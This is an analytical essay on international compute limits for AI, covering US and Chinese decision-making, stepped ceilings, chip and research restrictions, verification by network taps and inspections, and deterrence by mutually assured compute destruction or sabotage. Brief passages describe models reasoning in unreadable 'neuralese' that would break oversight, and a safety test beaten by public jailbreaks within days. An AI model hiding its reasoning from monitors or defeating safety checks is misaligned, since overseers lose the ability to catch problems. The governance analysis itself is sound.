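The American government's treatment of two Anthropic models shows how quickly an executive can impose and remove restrictions on AI. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those working for American companies, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials were worried about the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone the next day.

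On 26 June Anthropic said that the government would let it give Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted American companies and agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the commerce secretary lifted the restrictions on both models in a letter, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide. The European Union, which had been offered access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, lost it within days.

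If a compute limit worked through licences from the Commerce Department, it too would rest on one department's discretion. A similar letter could end it, and foreign governments might have no more warning than the European Union had. But these restrictions covered access to finished models, so lifting them didn't require anyone to train anything. The episode also took place in peacetime and doesn't show how officials would treat a limit that Congress had written or that another great power was relying on.

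### How would China decide?

Far less is public about how China would make such a decision. The constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, the power to ratify and abrogate important treaties. The committee normally meets about every two months and can hold extra sessions. In practice, the leaders of the Communist Party decide, and Xi Jinping heads both the party and the commission that commands the armed forces. Nobody outside that leadership is likely to block a withdrawal it wants.

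China would also have little trouble carrying out the decision. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property and facilities. Friedman considers China good at directing companies and mobilising industry, but much less suited to making believable promises that limit the party's discretion. Its leaders have reversed a major policy quickly before. In December 2022, within about two weeks of large street protests, they dropped most of the strict Covid controls they had kept for almost three years.

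China still wouldn't necessarily be the first to lift a compute limit. A small leadership that fears losing control of AI, or of the people who run it, could keep the limit despite public pressure that might sway an American president. But foreign governments would have few signs of which way the leadership was leaning, because there would be no election campaign or open parliamentary debate to follow.

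This difference would make it harder to build domestic legal safeguards into a treaty. The United States and China could both promise to put the limit into law and require a legislative vote to remove it. The American law would sometimes restrain a president, but the Chinese law probably wouldn't restrain China's leaders. American senators might well reject a safeguard that bound only their own side and ask for one that worked on the chips themselves.

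## Can the limit be designed so that lifting it changes less?

Legal safeguards work only if leaders obey them, but a shortage of chips would constrain even leaders who ignore the law. The designers of a compute limit can therefore make lifting it change less by reducing the overhang, the gap that developers could quickly close without the limit. They could raise the ceiling in steps, hold down the supply of chips or restrict research into better methods. They could also agree in advance on what would raise the limit, so that a frightened government has an alternative to abandoning it.

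### Raising the ceiling in steps

If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every six months for three years, it grows 64-fold. If the ceiling on a training run stays fixed over that time, any government that lifts it can exploit a 64-fold gap. If the ceiling doubles every year, it rises 8-fold and leaves an 8-fold gap. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the stock would grow about 18-fold in three years, and doubling the ceiling yearly would leave a gap of just over twofold.

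Any gap on the first day adds to these figures. The Scher draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is less than a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs of early 2026, so a ceiling that started there and doubled every year would take almost seven years just to reach 10²⁶.

With a smaller gap, a state that broke the agreement would gain less over one that kept it. Developers would also learn from each size of run before attempting the next. The AI Impacts essay adds that smoother progress helps governments, auditors and standard-setters prepare for powerful AI.

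However, a stepped ceiling doesn't reduce what a government could achieve by lifting it. After three years the government has 64 times as many chips under either policy. With steps, developers have already made part of the advance legally, and their extra practice might help them use the remaining chips better. Steps therefore help much more if the main danger is a sudden jump than if it is the capability reached at the end.

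The main objection is that dangerous AI would arrive sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI requires 1,000 times the effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) that the ceiling allows on the first day. The table shows how long reaching that level would take, assuming the largest training runs would grow fivefold a year without a limit.

| Ceiling on training compute | If methods improve threefold a year | If methods improve 1.5-fold a year |
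|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6.3 years | 17 years |
| Doubles every year | 3.9 years | 6.3 years |
| No limit | 2.6 years | 3.4 years |

Yearly doubling brings the danger forward by 2.4 years if methods improve quickly and by almost 11 years if they improve slowly. It therefore brings the danger forward most under an agreement that is otherwise working well.

Nobody knows how much training compute would be dangerous. Stein-Perlman thinks time is more valuable to safety researchers shortly before dangerous models are built, when they have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. That is a reason to raise the limit in larger steps at first and smaller ones later.

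The designers would also have to decide whether each step needs approval. If both the United States and China must consent, a war between them would freeze the ceiling while chips accumulated. An automatic schedule would avoid this, but it would keep raising the ceiling after the inspectors had left.

### Holding down the number of chips

A cap on chips reduces what a government could achieve by lifting the limit on training. If the stock of chips stayed constant for three years, the 64-fold increase would not happen. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a mild version, which lets the treaty's council limit the yearly production of AI chips. Owners could replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but nobody could build up a reserve for a quick breakout. The cap would have to cover total computing capacity, because the same number of chips provides more computing power with each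 generation.

A cap on chip production alone could leave factories idle. A government at war could order them to run at full capacity and might receive the first extra chips within months. The draft is therefore stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips. Sales of chips between parties would normally be approved, but sales of the equipment would need the agreement of the whole council. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones. Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join the agreement, build up an industry and then leave.

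A much harsher option is to scrap the existing chips and dismantle the industry that makes them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. The industry depends on very few companies. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features, and two or three firms dominate the specialised memory that AI chips need. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. Few wars last that long, so a government would have little hope of winning a war by lifting the limit.

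People would lose most of what they now do with AI, and perhaps some other electronics, since factories use some of the same processes to make chips for phones. Scher and colleagues decided against this option because they think inspectors can track chips and check how owners use them, so the extra time isn't clearly worth these losses. That judgement is less convincing for a war in which the inspectors have left.

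The strongest argument against scarcity is that it makes hidden chips more valuable. In a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the AI Futures Project, a reader quotes the project's median estimate that a covert Chinese programme could acquire the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The project says this estimate doesn't account for the chance of detection. If 1.5 million is 0.5 percent of the world's total, the total is about 300 million. The next table shows how much the hidden chips matter, depending on what happens to the rest.

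| What happens to the legal stock | Legal stock in H100s | Hidden share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 100-fold | 30 billion | 0.005% |
| Stays constant | 300 million | 0.5% |
| Falls by 90% | 30 million | 5% |
| Falls by 99% | 3 million | 33% |

One member of the project argues that hidden chips would matter more if the industry were dismantled. Under Plan A, even 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner little advantage. In a world that had given up chips, the same number might be enough, particularly if the owner had spent a decade making its methods 10 or 100 times more efficient. This person still thinks dismantling the industry might be at least as good as Plan A.

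China would have another reason to object to a freeze. According to Tom Davidson's Forethought essay, the United States would hold 80 percent of the world's compute before the deal in Plan A, and China 8 percent. By 2040, growth under the plan would bring the US share down to 35 percent and China's up to 20 percent. A freeze would instead keep China at a tenfold disadvantage, which Beijing might refuse to accept in peacetime and would surely resent in a crisis. Davidson, however, worries that the shift under Plan A would make China much more likely to win a race if the deal collapsed.

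### Should hardware or software advance?

Unless the parties want a complete halt, they have to choose which source of progress to allow. Plan A lets the world build far more chips while it holds back new methods. Davidson leans towards the opposite, at least at first, banning the construction of new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly.

This would remove most of the danger that he calculates for a late collapse of Plan A, when the accumulated chips could make an intelligence explosion 25 to 600 times faster. It would also keep more companies and countries from getting enough compute to start such an explosion. Fewer forbidden methods would accumulate, because developers would use new ones as they found them.

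How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without any agreement. Davidson reasons that if an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction were only 10 percent, Plan A's data centres could make things much worse.

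The AI Futures Project prefers to expand hardware partly because plentiful compute lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. Many current models reason in ordinary language, which people can read for signs of trouble. A model that reasoned in internal numbers, which researchers call neuralese, might achieve the same results with less compute, but nobody could read its reasoning. With enough chips, the parties could ban neuralese and use larger models to make up for the lost efficiency.

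Davidson accepts that this is a big advantage. But he thinks somebody will eventually have to learn how to make neuralese systems safe, or the world will live indefinitely with a powerful technique that anyone might start using. Under his plan, researchers would work on the problem using today's more readable models, while having fewer chips made a catastrophic mistake less likely.

The project's other argument is that software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does. Inspectors can guard a data centre, but a spy can copy an algorithm, and under Plan A anyone could read it. One of the plan's authors estimates that covert projects could use about two-thirds of the progress from better methods and data, and a tenth of the progress from larger training runs, whose benefits would leak only if somebody stole the finished models. Covert projects could therefore use 38 percent of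 all progress if half came from each source, and might get most of it under a plan that relied entirely on software.

As remedies, Davidson suggests that developers could improve their security, favour methods that work only at large scale, and design software and chips together so that the software runs very inefficiently on anyone else's hardware.

The two sides are close. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that a version that mainly limited compute would address Davidson's concern and be easier to enforce. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter estimates that heavy restrictions on chip supply alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if algorithms kept improving. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer.

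He thinks this uncertainty is a reason to start with software. If software progress turned out to be too dangerous, the parties could switch to building data centres, though that would take a while. If they started with hardware and found they couldn't verify the deal, they would have to destroy enormously valuable data centres and factories, and the owners would fight to keep them.

For a wartime lifting, Davidson's freeze seems better. Covert projects are most dangerous while everyone else keeps the agreement, but the AI Futures Project itself forecasts that the agreement is more likely to collapse, which is when a large stock of chips is most dangerous. Plan A's safeguard, making the newer chips easy to destroy, has to work in the middle of a crisis, whereas a freeze has its effect before the crisis starts. A freeze doesn't remove existing chips, though, and a government could still take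 those from commercial users for one very large training run.

### Restricting research into better methods

Even with a fixed ceiling and stock of chips, AI could advance through better methods. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall 27-fold in three years. A training job that once needed sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the Scher draft leaves unmonitored, would then need less than one. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try.

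A sudden discovery could be worse than steady progress, because with steady progress inspectors would at least have some warning that the limit was losing its effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways of spreading a training run across many small clusters. States would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

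If this worked, a government that lifted the compute limit would have few new methods to use. It would have to restart research as well as training, with specialists who had spent years on other things. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions of this kind.

Governments have controlled ideas before. A 1946 American law makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it, unless officials release it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. After the Cold War, an international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Scher and colleagues suggest that similar incentives could discourage AI researchers from joining secret projects.

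Inspectors would find research much harder to check than chips. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical, so inspectors could plausibly monitor most of today's key people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a handful of them could explore a new approach on ordinary computers.

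Inspectors would also check that larger training runs use only approved techniques, since an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. They would miss a method that a defence ministry was saving for a war, because the check would detect only methods used in monitored runs.

Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a state which keeps inspectors out of its military data centres will probably keep them out of secret laboratories. A government that recruited many top researchers for a secret project might reveal the project by doing so. There would be no such recruitment to notice if AI systems did the research, and Barnett warns that companies are racing to automate it.

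Even people who want to slow AI down disagree about banning publication. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion wants only researchers with security clearances to see advanced work, with Chinese officials stationed permanently in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. One of the plan's authors replies that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another participant argues that if somebody discovered an extremely efficient method, both governments would know about it, and each could use it without the other finding out. During a war, each would probably assume that the other was using it.

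### Agreeing on what would raise the limit

The designs described so far reduce what a government could gain by lifting the limit. A relaxation condition could also give a government a reason to wait, because the limit would rise once the parties agreed that the condition had been met. Finke imagines a series of gradual increases, the last large enough to end the limit in practice.

He judges possible conditions by four criteria. A condition is accurate if meeting it shows that the danger has fallen, even when companies with money at stake are trying to meet it and opponents are trying to prevent that. It is verifiable if all parties can tell whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if it leaves states enough freedom to act should they change their minds about AI. It has precedent if something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

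| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A set end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
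| Conditions written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, such as cyberattacks and unemployment. It is the only condition Finke rates high on accuracy, which he considers the most important criterion. He ranks sovereignty second, verifiability third and precedent last, on the assumption that governments are deeply worried about AI.

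The best choice depends on how the criteria are ranked. Finke gives no numbers, but suppose high, medium and low are worth three, two and one points, and the criteria have weights of four, three, two and one in his order. Preparedness then comes first, with 23 points out of a possible 30, ahead of the absence of incidents with 21. If all four criteria count equally, the set end date scores highest. Governments at war would probably care more about verification and freedom of action than Finke assumes, so they might prefer a set end date even though safety researchers would want a test.

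A good test is hard to write. Finke describes a system that testers spent 3,000 hours trying to trick into producing harmful output. None of them succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A limit that depended on the original test might have risen because of a defence that was about to fail.

Other conditions can be manipulated. If the limit could be lifted only after a period with few AI-related incidents, someone who wanted to keep it could deliberately cause more. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A clean record with today's models would also be little evidence about the safety of stronger ones. If the condition were a global AI project that had to include a particular country, that country could keep the limit in place by staying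 out.

A government may be less likely to break the limit in a crisis if it believes the limit will soon rise. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and a government at war wants to train a model with ten times as much. If it expects no increase for years, it has to break the limit or do without the model. If it expects the limit to rise to 10²⁷ FLOP in six months, it can prepare while it waits. Preparation would take one to three months anyway, so breaking the limit would let training start only three to five months earlier. Breaking it would also end the government's ability to monitor other states' data centres and give its rivals a reason to exceed the limit at once.

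That only works if the government believes the increase will come. Two countries at war wouldn't count on an increase that either could veto. It would be more credible if a technical body could certify, without their approval, that the condition had been met, but nobody can promise that researchers will solve a safety problem within six months. Tying the increase more closely to the danger therefore makes it harder for a government to rely on getting it by a particular date.

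Raising the limit for everyone would also help reassure a government that feared falling behind, because its own developers could legally advance too. It would do little for a government that wanted to get ahead of its enemy.

### If the limit goes anyway

Safety research done under the limit could make a later lifting less dangerous. One of Plan A's authors estimates the chance of a great future at 95 percent after a well-managed ten-year slowdown, 50 percent after ten years of strict compute caps with no exception for safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and a limit that collapsed after three years would presumably achieve much less. They still suggest that how people use the time matters as much as its length. The Scher draft would let the treaty's technical body approve exceptions for safety evaluations, including training runs above the ceiling.

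The research would help most if the new models resembled the ones researchers had studied. The same author points out that much of the safety work from a long pause before the Transformer would have been useless afterwards. A government in a hurry might switch to neuralese as soon as it lifted the limit, which would break safety checks that depended on reading a model's reasoning. Stepped ceilings have an advantage because researchers would already have examined models much closer to the new ones.

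Safety methods would also have to be ones that engineers would still use in a rush. Engineers would probably keep methods that were already part of their normal training software, but might drop any that took months or used a lot of compute. Developers could also fully train models in advance that were safer but expensive to run, and store them with the necessary hardware. A government that could use these models if the limit broke down would have less need to train a new one immediately.

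Better safety could also make a government more willing to lift the limit. Suppose lifting it would add 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and safety research cuts that to 5 but raises the chance that the government lifts the limit from 20 percent to 30. The overall added risk falls from 2 percentage points to 1.5, so the research is still worthwhile. It would do more harm than good only if it more than doubled the chance that the limit is lifted. That could happen if the government was already close to accepting the risk. A government that would accept an added risk of 7 percentage points, as in the earlier example of a state at war, would keep the limit when the added risk was 10 points and lift it when the added risk was 5.

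## Can other states detect, block or deter a lifting?

A government willing to accept the dangers of lifting the limit might still hold back if it expected other states to find out and stop it. Those states would have to distinguish forbidden uses of AI chips from permitted ones. Most methods for doing this require access to the buildings where the chips are, and war would probably end that access.

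### How would other states check compliance?

Under Plan A, each country first declares its AI chips and moves them to licensed data centres, where the other side can send inspectors. According to Astral Codex Ten, the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help to trace existing chips, while auditors at the factories would track new ones. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, so inspectors could ignore laptops and small firms' servers.

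Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to find out. Chips could record their own activity using built-in security features. Separate devices could copy the data that passes between chips, or measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three ways rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. All six are meant to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months. They would therefore suit a limit near the size of today's largest training runs much better than the Scher draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which far fewer chips could reach.

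Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives a detailed design for using the copying devices, which are called network taps. A tap turns all the traffic entering or leaving a group of AI servers into hashes, short codes that anyone with the original data can recompute but that don't reveal the data. The foreign government receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. Later, the foreign government picks some hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre. These computers repeat the declared calculation and report whether it gives the same result and follows the rules.

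Random checks can be enough to catch a state that cheats in secret, because the state has to escape notice every time. If inspectors checked one piece of traffic in a thousand and a forbidden project produced 5,000 pieces, they would have about a 0.7 percent chance of missing all of them.

### How ready are these methods?

In mid-2025, specialists disagreed widely about how soon the technical methods could work. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states couldn't yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the most optimistic experts expected large-scale production, within two years and for tens of millions of dollars, of monitoring hardware that rival states could rely on, while the most pessimistic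 thought it impossible.

Engineers have since made the designs more specific. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record everything passing between a data centre and the outside world, though the design is still schematic. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at this boundary would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price. Monitoring the much heavier traffic inside the data centre would be harder. Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on what a first working system should include.

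Astral Codex Ten expects the technology for Plan A to take one to two years. That might be long enough to build the devices, but the devices would also have to withstand testing by people paid to defeat them. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. A government that adopted a limit quickly would therefore have to rely at first on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which need little new technology but are less certain to work.

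### What would still work without inspectors?

An inventory would go out of date after the inspectors left. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips made after their departure would provide 38 percent of the total within six months. The share would be smaller if the war stopped production in Taiwan.

Monitoring devices might keep sending hashes for a while, but Cankaya's design assumes that guards watch the site and inspectors check the wiring. After a few weeks in which only the owner had access to the equipment, the enemy would have little reason to trust the hashes. If the owner unplugged the devices, the enemy would notice at once that the hashes had stopped, though in a war it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the owner, a power cut or a damaged cable.

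Satellites would still be useful. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* already uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the size, power demand and construction time of large sites. These methods can reveal a new data centre, but they can't easily show that an existing one has switched from running models to training them. Harack and colleagues similarly consider methods that don't need the other state's cooperation useful mainly for seeing the broad shape of its activities.

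| Method | What it can show | Readiness | After the inspectors leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips a state has, and where | Possible now with cooperation | Goes out of date |
| Taps and power sensors | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Designs, unproven against a hostile state | May keep sending, but trust fades |
| Security features in chips | What each chip has done | Some exist, but a hostile state might defeat them | May keep working, but trust fades |
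| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and hidden projects | Available now | End |
| Whistleblowers | Almost any violation | Available now | Face greater danger |
| Satellites | Construction and power supply | In use | Continue unless the enemy disables them |
| Other intelligence | Almost any violation, with uncertain reliability | In use | Continues, with more false leads |

A rival government would probably notice very large-scale preparations, but could easily miss a training run in a data centre it already knew about. A lock on the chips could help prevent such a run, because the chips would stop working unless the rival kept giving permission.

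### How would mutually assured compute destruction work?

Plan A includes such locks. Under mutually assured compute destruction, each side's new chips would stop working unless the other side kept sending them encrypted messages. Each country would also build its new data centres within easy reach of the other, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the agreement broke down, either government could stop the messages, send troops to seize the other's data centres, or both. Kokotajlo expects that staff facing capture would destroy their chips to keep them from the enemy.

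The plan deliberately puts the data centres where their owners would find them hard to defend. Mongolia has no coast and borders only China and Russia, so American forces would struggle to reach it. One of the plan's authors fears that if the data centres were further from the rival, the two sides would be more likely to fight over them, or wouldn't bother to destroy them. Kokotajlo isn't committed to Canada or Mongolia and thinks several countries would host the data centres in return for money or influence over AI.

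Each country would also keep a protected reserve equal to its computing power before the agreement. This would change the balance between them if the newer chips were gone, according to Davidson's Forethought essay:

| Share of the world's computing power | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2040, before destruction | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| After destruction, with only the reserves left | 80% | 8% | 12% |

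Destruction would favour the United States, which would go from having less than twice China's computing power to having ten times as much. But both countries would lose almost all their computing power. If the world's stock had grown 10,000-fold since the agreement, the United States would keep about 1/4,400 of its stock and China about 1/25,000.

The effect might reverse over a longer period. China would still have the published methods and probably the latest chip technology. Davidson thinks China's industrial strength could then make it dominant. But gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so in most wars the American reserve would matter more than China's ability to rebuild.

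The reserves would also be large enough to train new models. If the world had about 300 million H100s at the time of the agreement, as the AI Futures Project's estimates imply, the American reserve would be equivalent to 240 million, or 160 times the capacity of today's largest data centre. Mutually assured compute destruction could therefore slow a race to roughly its pace before the agreement, but it couldn't prevent one. Kokotajlo similarly describes the aim as a return to the situation before the deal.

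### Would the rival notice in time?

Davidson doubts that a rival could detect a violation fast enough. His estimates imply that an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. A rival that needed five days to notice the violation and decide what to do would miss a third of the explosion in 2033 and all of it in 2040. If each tenfold increase in compute only doubled the explosion's speed, the rival would miss 5 percent of it in 2033 and 22 percent in 2040.

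The state that broke the deal might also copy its new model and methods to a safe place before losing the data centre. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, though he admits that engineers have to look for weaknesses in order to fix them.

Kokotajlo proposes that data centres doing AI research publish their activity logs in real time. Monthly inspections would give the owner a month to cheat between visits, and inspectors might mistake dangerous work for harmless research. Foreign governments and rival companies could examine public logs immediately. This seems a good solution in peacetime, but a government at war would probably stop publishing before it did anything forbidden. Its enemy then couldn't tell whether it was hiding a violation or keeping ordinary military secrets.

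Another objection, from a reader of the Forethought essay, is that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give results, take a fixed time however many chips a developer has. This makes a 14-hour explosion hard to believe and would give rivals more time.

Even with more time, other states might not agree on what they had detected. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that radar can detect missiles after launch, but the warning of an intelligence explosion might come from a panel of experts who often disagree. A compute limit would help because it is easier to judge whether a training run has passed a fixed number of FLOP than whether a new method is dangerous.

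### Could the rival destroy the chips in time?

A state planning to break the deal might prepare troops to defend its foreign data centres, or secretly disable the locks. To make this harder, Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres and from the countries around them. Kokotajlo would use both locks and foreign sites, so that one might still work if the other failed.

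The locks would need a time limit, which is difficult to set. If each message kept the chips running for a day, a 14-hour intelligence explosion could finish before they stopped. If each message lasted an hour, a damaged cable could accidentally shut down much of both economies, and such accidents would be more common in a war.

The problem also gets harder as more countries catch up. If Europe could start its own intelligence explosion, some of its data centres might be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then depend on China to destroy some of them, and Davidson warns that China and Europe could instead cooperate against the United States.

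A lock might also be too easy to use. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any monitoring system that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. A neutral state could hold one of the keys, for example. Requiring joint approval would protect each country from a hasty decision by its rival, but it would slow the response.

### Would the rival choose to do it?

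Davidson worries most that the threat of retaliation would discourage states from enforcing the deal. In nuclear deterrence, the United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would retaliate. Similarly, even if the United States had broken the deal, China would have a reason not to destroy American data centres, because the United States would then destroy China's. China could avoid that loss by joining the race instead.

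Destruction wouldn't help China win the race either. The American developers might already have copied their new model to the reserve, and China's share of the remaining computing power would fall. China would also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry, or the United States could quickly rebuild. Plan A would put these in zones that the rival could easily attack, so Davidson expects carrying out the threat to destroy most of the physical economy.

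Suppose China would lose 30 percent of what it values from all this, and might lose everything to an American superintelligence. It should go ahead only if destruction would reduce the chance of losing everything by more than 30 percentage points. That threshold would rise as China's economy came to depend more on AI.

Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge but thinks this is good, because governments would then destroy data centres only to prevent something worse, and would settle smaller disputes, such as those over tariffs, through ordinary diplomacy. He also accepts that the threat could fail. In his example, a new American president is enthusiastic about AI, and researchers have made real progress on safety. Other governments aren't convinced that superintelligence would be safe, but they aren't frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo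 thinks this would still be safer than no deal, since the world would have had several more years to prepare.

To make the threat more credible, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. Leaders would then not be tempted to back down, but people would also lose the chance to catch a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A system that watched for forbidden AI research would have to interpret much less definite evidence than one that watched for missiles.

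The threat works only if the rival notices the lifting, can respond and chooses to do so. If the chances of these three steps are 80, 80 and 40 percent respectively, the rival has a 26 percent chance of carrying out the threat. In Gan's model of a monitored pause, breaking out secretly stops being worthwhile once the chance of a timely response reaches 32 percent. Gan assumes that the response is a race. Losing every new data centre might be worse than that, so a 26 percent chance could be enough to deter a lifting. But if the chance that the rival chooses to respond fell to 10 percent, the chance of it carrying out the threat would be only 6 percent, and even perfect monitoring would raise that only to 8 percent.

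### Would a threat of sabotage work better?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, perhaps with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, by bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough for the threat to be credible.

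This avoids part of Davidson's last problem. A government could attack one project without first making its own economy vulnerable to the rival, though it would still risk retaliation. A covert cyberattack might also let both governments avoid a public confrontation.

Sabotage might only delay the project, but a delay could mean that the new AI arrived after the war had ended. If sabotage postponed the AI from nine months after the start of the war to 18 months, the chance that the war was still going when the AI arrived would fall from 33 to 24 percent. That would cut the expected military benefit of lifting the limit by about a quarter, even if the project eventually succeeded.

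Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states would have more trouble observing each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A threat can't deter a state that expects to keep its project hidden. If a government mistook another state's harmless research for a bid for dominance, it might attack. Inspections under a compute limit would reduce both dangers, at least until a war ended the inspections.

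*To MAIM or not to MAIM* calls the threat unrealistic, and argues that the race for AI increases the incentive to strike first at a competitor's AI infrastructure. It recommends making AI systems harder to knock out, as good security does for computer networks. Plan A does the opposite by making the newer data centres easy to destroy. Better protection would make a surprise attack less tempting in a crisis, but it would also protect a state that had lifted the limit. The choice between these approaches depends on whether governments are more afraid of an unprovoked attack or of a rival that lifts the limit and can't be stopped.

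### What are the threats worth once states are fighting?

Either threat can restrain a government only if it expects compliance to protect its data centres. In a war between the United States and China, each side would have reasons to attack the other's data centres anyway, because armed forces would be using AI to plan operations and carry out cyberattacks. A government that expected its data centres to be bombed whatever it did would lose little by training a forbidden model in them first.

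Mutually assured compute destruction has a further weakness in wartime. Kokotajlo names a war over Taiwan as one way the deal could break down, and the plan is to destroy the newer data centres if the deal fails. They might therefore be gone in the first days of the war, even if neither side had broken the rules on AI. The threat of destroying them could then no longer deter either government, but both would still have their reserves.

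The armed forces would also avoid depending on chips that the enemy could switch off, so both countries would probably plan in advance to run their military AI in the reserves. A training run there would have to compete with military AI for chips, which might discourage a government from lifting the limit more than the original threat did.

Both threats are most useful against a state that is already fighting someone else. If the United States were at war with Russia but at peace with China, it would have a lot to lose from Chinese sabotage. But if it lifted the limit anyway and China carried out the threat, the United States might soon be at war with both countries.

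The threats could also start a war. Kokotajlo wants destroying the data centres to be a way to avoid a world war, which is why Plan A puts them abroad. Chinese missiles hitting data centres in Virginia, close to Washington, could easily lead to a general war, while switching off chips in Mongolia might kill nobody. That is an advantage, but sending troops to seize the sites would be much more dangerous. China would have to invade Mongolia, and the United States would have to seize Chinese property in Canada, which would draw both host countries into the conflict.

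A government might also use the threat for purposes unrelated to AI. The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan imagines that China's economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. China might then gain an advantage by starting a round of destruction in which both sides lost their chips. Chinese leaders might worry that an unstable American president would start one for no good reason. In a crisis over Taiwan, each side would have to consider whether the other was about to act and whether to act first.

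### Could reassurance do better?

A government that fears its rival is about to lift the limit may need evidence that the rival is still keeping to it more than it needs a weapon. Threats don't provide that evidence, and in a war they may make it harder to get. Such evidence would do little to restrain a government that simply wanted to get ahead, but models of the race suggest that fear could cause many liftings.

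Neutral inspectors could replace the American and Chinese ones when war began. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a partial precedent in Ukraine, where it has kept staff at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant since September 2022. The staff mainly monitor safety, and their access has often been limited, but both sides have tolerated foreign experts at a sensitive site near the front. The parties to a compute agreement would do best to choose the inspectors and their countries before a war, since two governments at war might not agree on any.

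These inspectors could guard the monitoring devices and keep sending the hashes through a neutral country. Under Cankaya's design, a government can challenge old hashes as long as the owner still has the data. Two enemies could therefore keep records during the fighting and postpone some checks until a ceasefire. A government might find it easier to wait if it knew the evidence would survive.

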